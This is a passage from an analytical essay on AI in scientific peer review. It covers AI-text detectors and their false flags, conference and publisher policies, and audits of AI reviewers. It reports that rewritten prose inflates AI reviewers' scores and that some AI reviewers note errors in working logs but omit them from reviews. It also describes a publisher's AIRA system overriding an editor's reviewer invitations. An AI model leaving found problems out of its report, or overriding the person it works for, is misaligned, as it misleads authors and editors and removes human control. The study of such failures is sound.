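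Reviewers also write more than one review each. Someone with five reviews would have about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one wrongful flag if the errors were independent. But they may not be, because a person whose natural style resembles an LLM's could be flagged repeatedly, which would look like proof of guilt to a programme chair.

The right error rate for a detector depends on whether the rules allow reviewers to polish their text with AI. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 for fully human text, which would mean eight wrongful flags in 80,000 reviews. That figure is Pangram's own, and the company sells the detector, so it has an obvious reason to advertise a low rate. If the conference allowed polishing and half of the reviews were polished, the 3.1 percent that Saha and colleagues measured would produce 1,240 wrongful flags.

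### Pangram's verdict on papers

NeurIPS went further than ICML and rejected papers on the basis of Pangram's scores. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the track's chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions without a normal appeal. For another 123, the chairs told authors to show that their use of AI had been acceptable or face rejection.

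Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share that it classifies as AI-generated. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7 percent of papers scored at least 90 percent. The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could lead Pangram to classify a whole long passage as AI-generated, so they tested the same papers on the same model with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90 percent fell to 12.7 percent. Passage length alone therefore determined whether hundreds of papers appeared to be almost entirely AI-generated.

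To their credit, the chairs chose the more cautious setting and publicly explained why. They also ran Pangram on 159 papers that another conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT, and all scored below 50 percent. But they used passages from only ten papers to test which kinds of editing Pangram would flag. Saha and colleagues think a paper that had only been polished would be unlikely to have more than half its passages flagged by chance, though they add that an author's style could make the errors cluster.

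One of the thresholds seems unfair. A score of 90 percent normally led to rejection without appeal, but 50 percent was enough if the authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration. This lower threshold caught 22 papers. The chairs presumably saw a high score as evidence that a declaration of no AI use was false. But an author whom Pangram wrongly flags is likely to have truthfully declared no AI use, and so would face a lower threshold than someone who admitted using it, with no normal right of appeal.

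Those who could appeal had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits, and an analysis of the changes. Many researchers could do this because they write in online editors that save old versions, but it would be harder for someone who had drafted offline and kept only the final file. NeurIPS defended putting the burden on authors by saying that reviewers should not have to work out who used AI responsibly. That is a fair point about limited time, but authors had even less chance to examine Pangram's evidence than the chairs had to examine the authors' evidence.

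### ICLR's alternative

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, allowed reviewers to use LLMs for its 2026 reviews if they disclosed any use and took responsibility for the result. Unlike ICML, ICLR also required area chairs to disclose their use.

ICLR publishes its reviews, and in November 2025 Pangram ran its detector on all of them and announced that 21 percent, or 15,899, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues doubt that figure because, in their tests, the detector labelled as "AI" over 90 percent of reviews that an LLM had expanded from a human reviewer's main points. The 15,899 therefore probably include many in which a person had formed at least some of the opinions. ICLR's policy allowed some such help if the reviewer disclosed it.

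The day after Pangram's announcement, ICLR (2025) promised to punish people who broke its rules. It planned to use detectors to choose which reviews to examine more closely, and to rely on area chairs to identify the bad ones. Authors could send their area chair a confidential message with evidence of false claims or invented references. ICLR warned that reviewers who submitted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

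ICLR's later account (2026) describes a gentler approach. The conference ran two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat this as one sign of quality among others, much as they would treat an unusually short review. ICLR did not want to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but whose judgements were reasonable. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work would lose their place in the reviewer pool.

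Requiring two detectors to agree should reduce false accusations, although detectors trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. More importantly, a mistaken flag did not automatically get anyone's paper rejected. An area chair who knew the subject could read the flagged review and ignore the flag if the criticisms were sound, but a tired one could dismiss a good review because of the flag, and the reviewer might never find out.

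ICLR was stricter where people could check the evidence. It used software to find references to nonexistent publications in submitted papers. The software made many mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each paper with flagged references. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed fakes and let their authors appeal. An author could win an appeal by producing the publication, but there is no equivalent way to prove that one wrote a paragraph oneself.

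*Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, written by a reviewer who worked under ICML's permissive policy, also argues for judging the review rather than the tool. LLMs had helped this reviewer notice unfair comparisons between methods that they would otherwise have missed. They then received a review of their own paper that gave it the lowest possible score and listed more than twenty weaknesses, several of them factually wrong. They suspected an LLM but had no proof. They propose removing reviewers who repeatedly behave like this, whatever software they use. This would cover people who write bad reviews without an LLM, which ICML's ban could not, but someone would still have to check the objections in a review to know that they were bad.

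ICLR's approach has the same drawback, and it also depends on people disclosing their use honestly. Its rules for 2027 require more evidence. Reviewers who polish their text with an LLM must submit what they gave it, including every message in a longer exchange. ICLR will treat a substantial mismatch between a reviewer's initial report and the final review as misrepresentation, and may reject all of that reviewer's papers. Authors will not see the initial reports, but senior area chairs can, so if an author disputes an objection, the chairs can check whether the reviewer had raised it before using the LLM.

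## Tests of whether AI reviewers examine what they judge

An editor who judges reviews by their quality, as ICLR tries to, needs to know whether a verdict is based on the paper. Researchers can test this in AI reviewers by altering papers. If they add an error, a reviewer that examines the work should notice it. If they change only the authors' names or the wording, the verdict should stay roughly the same. In such experiments in 2026, AI reviewers' performance ranged from dismal to better than that of many human reviewers, and much of the difference came from the model and its instructions.

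### Two older models and 165 papers

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open-weight models that can read both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large. Both were well behind the leading models by the time the audit came out in August. They reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR in September 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the papers could not have been in that data. The sample included 50 papers that human reviewers had scored highly, 50 borderline ones and 50 clear rejections. Across all conditions, the models wrote 9,900 reviews.

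Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average score of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear successes 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models gave all three groups averages between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10. An operator could correct generous scores by subtracting a few points, but that would not separate good papers from bad ones when their scores barely differ.

Revisions may explain part of the models' high scores. ICLR publishes the final version of an accepted paper, which the authors have usually improved since the human reviewers saw it. But the public version of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read, and the models gave those papers about 7 too.

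Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers. Each contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could have found it. For example, an abstract might give a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results gave 2.25. With ordinary instructions, the models found 12.1 percent of the errors and missed every reversed trend. When explicitly told to check claims against the tables and figures, they found 22.2 percent.

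The models reviewed less well when they were given the figures, giving higher scores and finding fewer errors. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them, although Alharbi had told the models to write "not assessable". At best, those descriptions came from the captions and surrounding text.

The authors' affiliations made almost no difference to the scores. Alharbi attributed the papers to highly ranked universities or to invented, obscure ones. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for those attributed to prestigious universities and 7.38 for those attributed to obscure ones, and Pixtral's scores were just as steady. This is welcome, because human reviewers tend to favour famous institutions. But favouritism can hardly show when a model gives nearly every paper about 7, so the test is worth repeating on a model that can tell good papers from bad.

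Alharbi then had Qwen act as editor, giving it the paper and pairs of reviews. Its decisions matched ICLR's 60.6 percent of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepts any paper with an average score of at least 6. That rule presumably accepted almost every paper, since most averages were around 7. Each decision came with a written assessment, but an author who received one would not have known that simply averaging the scores matched ICLR's decisions just as often.

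The audit has some weaknesses. Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged which errors the reviews had found, though a human check of 63 of those judgements found 92 percent agreement. Alharbi also did not ask people to look for the same errors.

### What newer models find

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a similar test on much stronger models. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected the mathematics, the numbers, the citations or the consistency of the text. The table shows the share of these errors that three commercial models found, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of instructions.

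| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

The errors differ from Alharbi's, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but 12 percent is clearly a poor guide to what a good model can do. The models in this table are also out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, and either might do better.

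With the short request, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two small open-weight models, built specifically to review papers or find errors in them, found less than 3 percent. A conference that chose a purpose-built reviewer could therefore miss nearly every error, though the reviews might still read well.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, which lets Claude run programs and fetch other papers. Given the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper, wrote no checking programs and found no more errors than Claude without tools. Given the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 longer programs and found 91 percent of the numerical errors. It never opened a cited paper, however, and it found only 27 percent of the citation errors. The team's own system, Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47 percent.

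A model that can check a claim may not do so. An operator who wants the claim verified has to require the check and then look at the logs to see whether it happened.

On unaltered papers, less than a tenth of most systems' objections were clearly false, but for mathematical objections the share was 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Those two figures rely on Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether each objection was right, and the Skepthical team has an interest in how its competitors do. Even so, an editor who receives an AI's objection to a derivation should have someone check it before rejecting the paper.

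A model can also find an error and then fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one inserted error, in which the best AI reviewer caught 27 percent of the errors. Some of the others appeared in its working log but not in its review, a problem that AAAI's system also had.

### What human reviewers miss

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ to training or no training, and sent them papers with nine major errors inserted. Before training, they found fewer than three of the nine on average. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers find errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in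 a group of randomised trials.

The human reviewers read medical papers with different errors, so the results don't show that GPT-5.5 is two or three times as good as a human reviewer. A fairer comparison would have both review the same papers.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the original human reviews, and had three AI models review the same versions the human reviewers had seen. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

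| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of its criticisms were worthwhile. The scientists were particularly impressed when an AI reviewer had read the authors' computer code. One admitted that they don't regularly do this themselves because it takes too long.

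The comparison probably favours the models a little. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, which discourages trivial ones, whereas human reviewers could list every typo. The models also had to quote evidence for each point, while the human reviewers did not know they would be graded on evidence. The scientists' overall impressions were less favourable to AI, and they thought GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the best human one in 49 percent of cases.

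About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear. A common mistake among the AI reviewers was to say that something was missing from a paper when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave the equation. Authors can easily answer such an objection if they are allowed to reply.

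### When the experts were wrong

Physics provides stronger evidence of what the newest models can check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Each had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less.

In October 2026 they reported that GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, both solved 46.

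Chandra and colleagues initially gave Astra a lower score because they had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. If those experts had been refereeing a paper that contained Astra's answers, they could have rejected correct work and given a confident reason.

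This makes it hard to argue that an AI verdict on a calculation must be superficial, because a model that can redo the calculation can compare its answer with the paper's. Alharbi's findings about two much older models are very weak evidence about this ability.

The physicists gave Astra a clear question, but a reviewer has to notice which of a paper's forty equations needs checking. The Claude Code results show that a model may not use its abilities unless its instructions require it to.

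The open-weight models in the physics test did much worse. With web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Conferences and funders that prefer open-weight models because outsiders can rerun them may therefore be choosing models that miss more errors.

### Better wording, same science

If an AI reviewer is judging a paper's science, rewriting only the prose should not change its score much. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 ICLR papers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. Automated rewriting, with no new experiments, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The effect appeared with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Science News covered the problem in July in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026).

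The 0.45-point rise could get a borderline paper accepted, though it is not huge and clear writing deserves some credit. Baumann and colleagues found that where the rewriting went beyond style, it mostly added interpretations the results did not support. A reviewer who checked the claims against the data should have lowered the score.

*Beyond Imitation* (October 2026) presents an AI reviewer whose scores correlate well with human ones, unlike those of the models Alharbi tested. But this system and others often failed when the researchers tried to manipulate them. Agreement with human reviewers on honest papers therefore doesn't show that a system is safe to use once authors have a reason to game it.

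Flattery and good prose can also sway people. But Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, while a trick that works on a popular model could work wherever that model is used.

### Where there is no answer to check

All the error tests depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty and significance because these generally lack one.

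Even experts who read the same criticism disagree about how much it matters. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had a second scientist rate the criticisms of 27 papers. The two scientists agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on its significance. Part of the gap arose because they had three options for significance and only two for correctness. But on a measure that adjusts for chance agreement, they scored 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, so the number of options doesn't explain most of the gap.

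Whole committees disagree too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, that share would have been about 75 percent, so the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

This makes it hard to tell whether an AI reviewer judges importance badly. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and one that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Choosing between an accepted and a rejected paper by average human score identified the accepted one 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent by average AI score.

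Human scores matched the decisions better than AI scores did, but this does not show that people had recognised better science. Area chairs had used those same human scores to make the decisions. A typical paper also had more human reviews than AI ones, which made the human average steadier.

The physicists similarly complained that, in their experience, AI agents lack the "taste" to pick interesting problems, and that the agents dwell on details people find dull. The physicists acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that others may disagree. Their complaint fits with those about novelty and significance at AAAI, though neither measures how well a model judges importance.

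Some companies are selling such judgements anyway. The journalist Spichak reports that QED Science used its AI tool to rank the top 1 percent of preprints, and that researchers were divided over the ranking. An author whose preprint misses the top 1 percent gets no specific criticism to respond to.

### Many reviewers, one model

Conferences ask several people to review a paper partly because they notice different things. This works much less well if the reviewers all rely on the same model. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a probability *m* of missing a particular flaw. Suppose also that in a fraction *c* of cases they behave as one reviewer, because they all consult the same model and it gives them the same answer, and that otherwise their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then:

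**P(all miss) = c × m + (1 − c) × m³**

If *m* is 40 percent, roughly GPT-5.5's rate in astrophysics, three fully independent reviewers would all miss the flaw 6 percent of the time. That figure rises to 23 percent if *c* is one half, and to 40 percent if the reviewers are completely dependent. The editor would see three reports that agree and might reasonably, but wrongly, take the agreement as confirmation.

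Different companies' models can share mistakes too, since they learn from much of the same text. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. The models' agreement mostly reflected something other than what the human reviewers had seen in the papers.

The reviews also repeated the same wording, so some of their questions probably drew little on the individual paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while no phrase of that kind appeared in the ICLR reviews of even 1 percent of papers.

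The effect was smaller in ICLR's real reviews. Pairs of AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This measure also picks up style, so two reviews could score as similar because both are long and polite.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues used a better measure, counting how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. When both reviewers were AI models, 21 percent of all possible pairs of criticisms matched, compared with about 3 percent when both were human. But the human reviews were about twice as long, and longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. Allowing for this, each AI criticism had on average roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review, while each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's. This reduces the difference from sevenfold to threefold,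 which is still large.

Some of this agreement may be appropriate, because three good reviewers should notice the same serious flaw. But the scientists also complained that the AI reviews were redundant. Together, the three models raised only 46 percent of the criticisms that human reviewers made, so a conference that replaced its human reviewers with three AI models would miss more than half of those criticisms.

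Replacing one human reviewer did little harm. A single AI reviewer covered 27 percent of another reviewer's criticisms, about the same share as a second human would. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had made, and most of those were correct. This supports AAAI's decision to add an AI review to the human ones.

But AAAI could count only the AI review it had commissioned. If reviewers privately use the same LLM, as many at ICML did with ChatGPT, an editor who receives reports from three people may be reading the same model's opinion three times.

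## Publishers' and funders' rules on AI in review

An editor who doesn't know that several reviewers used the same LLM can't take that into account. Publishers and funders have written rules to control reviewers' use of LLMs. Some publishers also run their own AI tools, under looser rules than they set for reviewers.

### What reviewers may do

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in August 2026. Reviewers may use AI to improve the language and structure of a report or to search for background literature, but only with "private" tools, which do not keep, share or learn from what people enter. They may not enter any part of the manuscript, and they should name the tool and its purpose in the report. Elsevier wants to protect authors' confidentiality and rights, and warns that AI may reach "incorrect, incomplete, or biased conclusions".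 Reviewers remain responsible for everything in their reports.

PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, has also revised its rules. Routledge and the PLOS Medicine Staff Editors (2026) announced the change on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* forbids reviewers and editors from using AI to summarise or evaluate a submission, but they may use it to translate or copy-edit their own comments, or to find published information relevant to the paper. Confidentiality is again one reason. PLOS also holds that assessing a paper must "fundamentally be done by humans", who can weigh it against other knowledge in the field.

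The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS, 2026) went further in October. Its referees may never use AI to formulate a report, and the editors strongly discourage using it to polish one. The editors would rather be too strict than too lenient while philosophers disagree about AI, and they think of philosophy as something people do for other people. They also learn a lot from a report's tone, which an LLM may change.

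PREreview is a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) sets out the October revision of the site's rules on AI. Reviewers must declare any AI that helped with the ideas or overall structure of a review, and should never give a model a whole preprint and ask it for a review.

| | May AI polish the report? | May AI read the paper? | Must the reviewer disclose AI use? |
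|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Yes, in a private tool | No | Yes, except basic spelling and grammar checks |
| PLOS | Yes, if the text reveals nothing confidential | No | Yes, though its FAQ exempts language editing |
| PREreview | Yes | Not the whole preprint | Yes, except occasional polishing |
| BJPS | Strongly discouraged | No | No rule for referees |

Funders have tended to ban AI from review outright. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. Its notice, NOT-OD-23-149, treats giving an application to an online AI tool as a breach of confidentiality, because the reviewer cannot know where the text will end up. A 2025 NIH notice added rules for applicants, refusing applications that AI had substantially developed and limiting each researcher to six applications a year, but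 did not relax the ban for reviewers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has a similar ban.

### How far confidentiality goes

Elsevier allows reviewers to polish their reports with AI, but the permission is narrow. In *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, Panda (2026) tells reviewers to be certain that they are not sharing any of the manuscript's text, data, figures or findings. A useful criticism usually mentions a finding. A reviewer could ask an LLM to polish "please explain the statistics more clearly", but not "twelve mice are too few to show that the drug halved tumour growth". Anyone who follows the rule strictly can therefore get help only with their vaguest sentences. PLOS's rule has the same effect.

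A reviewer who struggles with English needs the most help with the specific sentences in a report, and will be tempted to paste the whole report into an AI tool. Elsevier could allow this in a private tool at little risk to confidentiality, though a reviewer may find it hard to confirm that a tool is private. A model running on the reviewer's own computer would avoid most of that difficulty.

PREreview's rules cover preprints, which anyone can already read, so confidentiality hardly matters. Sansing still objects to giving a whole preprint to a model, because the company may train on it without the author's consent and the output may draw on other people's writing without credit. Sansing also argues that an author who wants an AI review "can prompt one for themselves", and that readers need to know whether a person or a machine wrote a review.

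Accuracy is a weaker reason for a ban than it was in 2023. The best models now find many errors that human reviewers miss, so a rule based on the models' mistakes needs regular revision. Responsibility is a more durable reason, but it doesn't justify banning every kind of AI evaluation. A reviewer who forms an opinion first, then runs a model on their own computer and checks whatever it suggests, can defend the whole report but has still broken PLOS's rule.

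PLOS could reply that an editor cannot tell this reviewer from one who pasted in the model's objections unread. That is a fair defence of a simple rule, but the same difficulty makes the rule hard to enforce.

### What disclosure can achieve

A good disclosure of AI use helps an editor decide which parts of a review to check. PLOS requires reviewers to name the tool, describe which parts of the review it affected and explain how they checked its output. Authors receive this information with the decision. An author who gets a dubious objection to a proof could then see that an LLM had suggested it, and ask the editor whether the reviewer had worked through the proof.

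Elsevier's suggested statement would help such an author less. The reviewer names the tool and its purpose, then confirms that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility. A reviewer who has barely read the LLM's draft can easily paste in the same statement. Despite ICML's rule on responsibility, about one in six reviewers who used LLMs were unwilling to stand behind every claim in their reviews.

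Disclosure rules also depend on people admitting to something that may count against them. *Peer-review using AI* (Smith, 2025) cites a survey by IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, in which 32 percent of researchers had used AI to support their reviews. But 57 percent would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on a paper they had written, and 42 percent would be unhappy even if it only augmented the report.

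Declaring AI use on PREreview has further disadvantages for the reviewer. PREreview puts an "AI-supported review" label near the top of the review and does not add the review to the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. The reviewer also gives up copyright in the review. Sansing (2026), in *PREreview platform news, 30 October 2026*, reports that PREreview added the label to older reviews as well, so people who had declared AI use under the previous rules got a more prominent label than they had expected.

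PREreview says it does not want to be punitive, and there is a decent argument for withholding credit from someone who did not write the review. But a reviewer who keeps quiet keeps the credit unless PREreview catches them. One who cared only about their own interests would disclose if:

**cost of disclosing < chance of detection × penalty for hiding it**

If reviewers faced the same chance of detection as under ICML's ban, roughly one in six, a deterrent penalty for hiding AI use would have to be about six times as bad for them as disclosing it. Most reviewers are more honest than this calculation assumes, but the rule has to work on those who aren't. PREreview investigates patterns such as one person publishing several long reviews with the same structure in a short time. Someone with a single undeclared AI review could easily avoid showing such a pattern.

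Some reviewers will break the rules without meaning to. PLOS requires reviewers to disclose "any AI use", but the FAQ in the same policy exempts improvements to grammar and clarity. PREreview doesn't require reviewers to disclose using AI to polish a few sentences, but does require them to disclose using it to polish all their reviews. It also requires them to disclose asking AI to review a preprint, although it tells them never to have AI review a whole preprint.

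### One paper in a thousand

The best figures on disclosure of AI use concern authors, not reviewers. Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, reports an analysis in *PNAS* of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only about 0.1 percent, or roughly 75 papers, explicitly disclosed any use of AI.

The share of papers that declared AI use is not a compliance rate, because some authors did not use AI and others used it in ways they did not have to declare. Elsevier, for example, exempts basic spelling and grammar checks (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). But even if only 1 percent of the papers, about 750, had involved AI use that should have been declared, 90 percent of those would lack the required declaration. If the share was 10 percent, 99 percent would lack it.

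Reviewers might declare AI use more often, since usually only the editor and the authors see their declarations, which therefore carry less public stigma. But they might also declare it less often, because nobody outside the journal can count the declarations or notice a missing one. Publishers hold the reports and could publish the number that contain a declaration. Comparing that number with an anonymous survey of the same reviewers would give a rough compliance rate.

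Penalties also differ for authors and reviewers. According to Blake, in August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics made undisclosed AI use by authors grounds for retraction. A reviewer has no paper at stake, but PLOS may stop using them or inform their employer. It may also correct or retract the article they reviewed, even if nobody has any concerns about its contents. An author could therefore lose a sound paper because of a stranger's conduct, whereas the ICML co-authors who lost papers this way knew the reviewer responsible.

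### Rules for journals

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index that vets the journals it lists, rejected an application from a journal that used AI to choose its peer reviewers (Hodgkinson, 2025, *Peer Review Week 2025, Rethinking Peer Review in the AI Era*). The journal did not describe the proprietary algorithm, and no person checked the invitations. DOAJ had other concerns about the journal, so the use of AI may not have been the only reason for the rejection.

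The choice of reviewers can decide whether a paper is accepted. A reviewer from the wrong field may miss a fatal flaw or reject a method because it is unfamiliar. Hodgkinson cites a test in which a GPT-4-based tool for suggesting reviewers did worse in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, and suggested some people who did not exist. GPT-4 is now a very old model. Software can catch invented people by looking them up, but unsuitable reviewers are harder to detect. Hodgkinson points out that there is no agreed measure of a good match, and that the rate at which people accept invitations to review is misleading because they often agree to review papers outside their expertise.

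After this case, DOAJ began requiring journals to have a policy on AI. The policy should commit the journal to disclosing its tools, validating them and having people check the results. DOAJ can enforce the requirement by refusing to list a journal, but it is less clear how it would discover that a journal was ignoring its own policy.

In November, the Association of University Presses announced a broader commitment, the University Press Charter, which 138 publishers from 31 countries had signed (AUPresses, 2026). Seven presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, founded the charter. Its signatories promise to put quality above volume and to support fair recognition for peer reviewers.

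The commitment on AI is loose. AUPresses summarises it as keeping human judgement at the centre of the presses' work, whereas the press release in Lord (2026), *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing*, puts human judgement at the centre of AI. Under either wording, a press could let software pick every reviewer, have an editor glance at the list and reasonably claim to comply. The charter invites presses to show what steps they have taken, but neither announcement mentions anyone who would check those steps or any penalty for taking none.

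### An editor overruled by software

In May 2026 Michael Okun, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, agreed to handle a manuscript for *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience*. The journal's publisher, Frontiers, uses an AI system called AIRA to find and invite reviewers. Singh Chawla (2026) reports what happened next in *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns*.

Okun invited about six researchers. Before any had accepted, AIRA began inviting others, and two of them, who Okun said had no relevant expertise, agreed to review. Frontiers told him to ignore AIRA's invitations and continue with his own. When one of his experts accepted, AIRA cancelled the rest of his invitations. Staff told him they could not turn the tools off, and he resigned in June. Okun wrote, "I have no intention of attaching my name to it," in a statement quoted in NeuroDojo's *Frontiers bypasses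 editors for algorithms* (2026).

Frederick Fenter, the publisher's chief executive editor, replied that editors have full discretion over who reviews a paper and can pause the invitations at any stage. This control is of little use to an editor who doesn't know about it, and staff had told Okun that it didn't exist. Fenter conceded that nobody had made it clear to Okun, and Frontiers began an internal review.

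Okun's experience may be unusual. Several other editors had noticed no such problems, though another, Shuzo Sakata, told Singh Chawla that the system had invited a reviewer after he had decided to reject a paper. Fenter said that 80 percent of handling editors find the automation helpful, and that the average time to find willing reviewers had fallen by 30 percent in a year. The time saved benefits authors, but it does not show that the reviewers were suitable, because the figure would also improve if two unsuitable people accepted quickly.

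Frontiers would not accept a reviewer deferring to AI. Its *AIRA Review Guide* tells reviewers to form independent judgements and editors that AI should not dictate outcomes. AIRA did not judge Okun's manuscript, and Fenter says that a person always makes the final decision. But AIRA did override a judgement about who was competent to assess the paper, while leaving Okun to answer for the result. Okun does not object to software that suggests experts, or even to full automation, so long as the journal is honest about it and doesn't put an editor's name on the work.

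### Publishers' own tools

Frontiers gives reviewers an AI assistant that can summarise a manuscript, extract its claims and find gaps, but forbids them to give the manuscript to any outside tool. A reviewer can therefore use an LLM to find gaps in a paper at Frontiers, through this assistant, but not at PLOS. Elsevier may follow Frontiers, since its head of generative AI policy told Panda that the company is building AI for reviewers into its editorial systems.

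Renee Hoch, who leads PLOS's publication ethics team, admits that publishers' interest in using AI themselves may seem "paradoxical or even hypocritical". In *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025), she answers that a journal can run its tools in a controlled environment where confidential papers do not become training data.

This is a good answer to the worry about confidentiality, but a secure server doesn't prevent the loss of rigour that Hoch also lists among the risks of reviewers using AI. A model that misreads a table on a reviewer's laptop will misread it on the publisher's computers too. The papers may not stay in house either, since PLOS's policy allows the publisher to upload unpublished work to web-based tools and share it with outside companies, though it promises to protect confidentiality where possible.

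PLOS also discloses less about its own tools than it requires of reviewers. A reviewer must name the tool and explain how they checked its output. PLOS says that its AI tools meet "strict internal standards for efficacy and data security", but the policy's description of these tools doesn't name them or state the standards. Elsevier lists some of the tasks it gives AI, such as finding reviewers and checking whether a paper fits a journal. It mentions a "rigorous evaluation of bias" but gives no results there.

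Publishers have some reason to be secretive about software that detects fraud, because cheats could learn to evade it. Knowing about a tool that selects reviewers would give cheats less to exploit. A journal could tell authors that software had suggested their reviewers and that a named editor had approved each one, without identifying the reviewers.

### Who bears the cost of unclear rules

*Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues, March 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who had organised or overseen reviewing at conferences on AI and human-computer interaction, and analyses 448 social media posts about AI in peer review. Thirteen of the interviewees distinguished between using AI for support, such as improving grammar, and using it to judge a paper's novelty or merit.

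Nine complained that journals and conferences lacked clear, enforceable rules. They thought institutions were vague partly because AI changes quickly, and partly because a firm rule might attract criticism or legal trouble. One said "nobody really wants to be the one making that definitive decision". Chakravorti and colleagues call this "strategic ambiguity". When an institution avoids deciding, each reviewer has to guess what it will tolerate, and each chair has to decide whether a reviewer guessed wrong.

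They argue that this harms junior researchers most. An early-career author has less power to contest a bad review and may believe it. One interviewee received a review that recommended rejection and described their paper as being about children with ADHD, which the paper never mentioned. The interviewee suspected an LLM had written it but could not be sure. A doctoral student in that position might hesitate to accuse an unknown reviewer, who could be a senior figure in a small field. Junior reviewers are also less likely to know what their colleagues consider acceptable, and conferences now recruit them in large numbers with little supervision.

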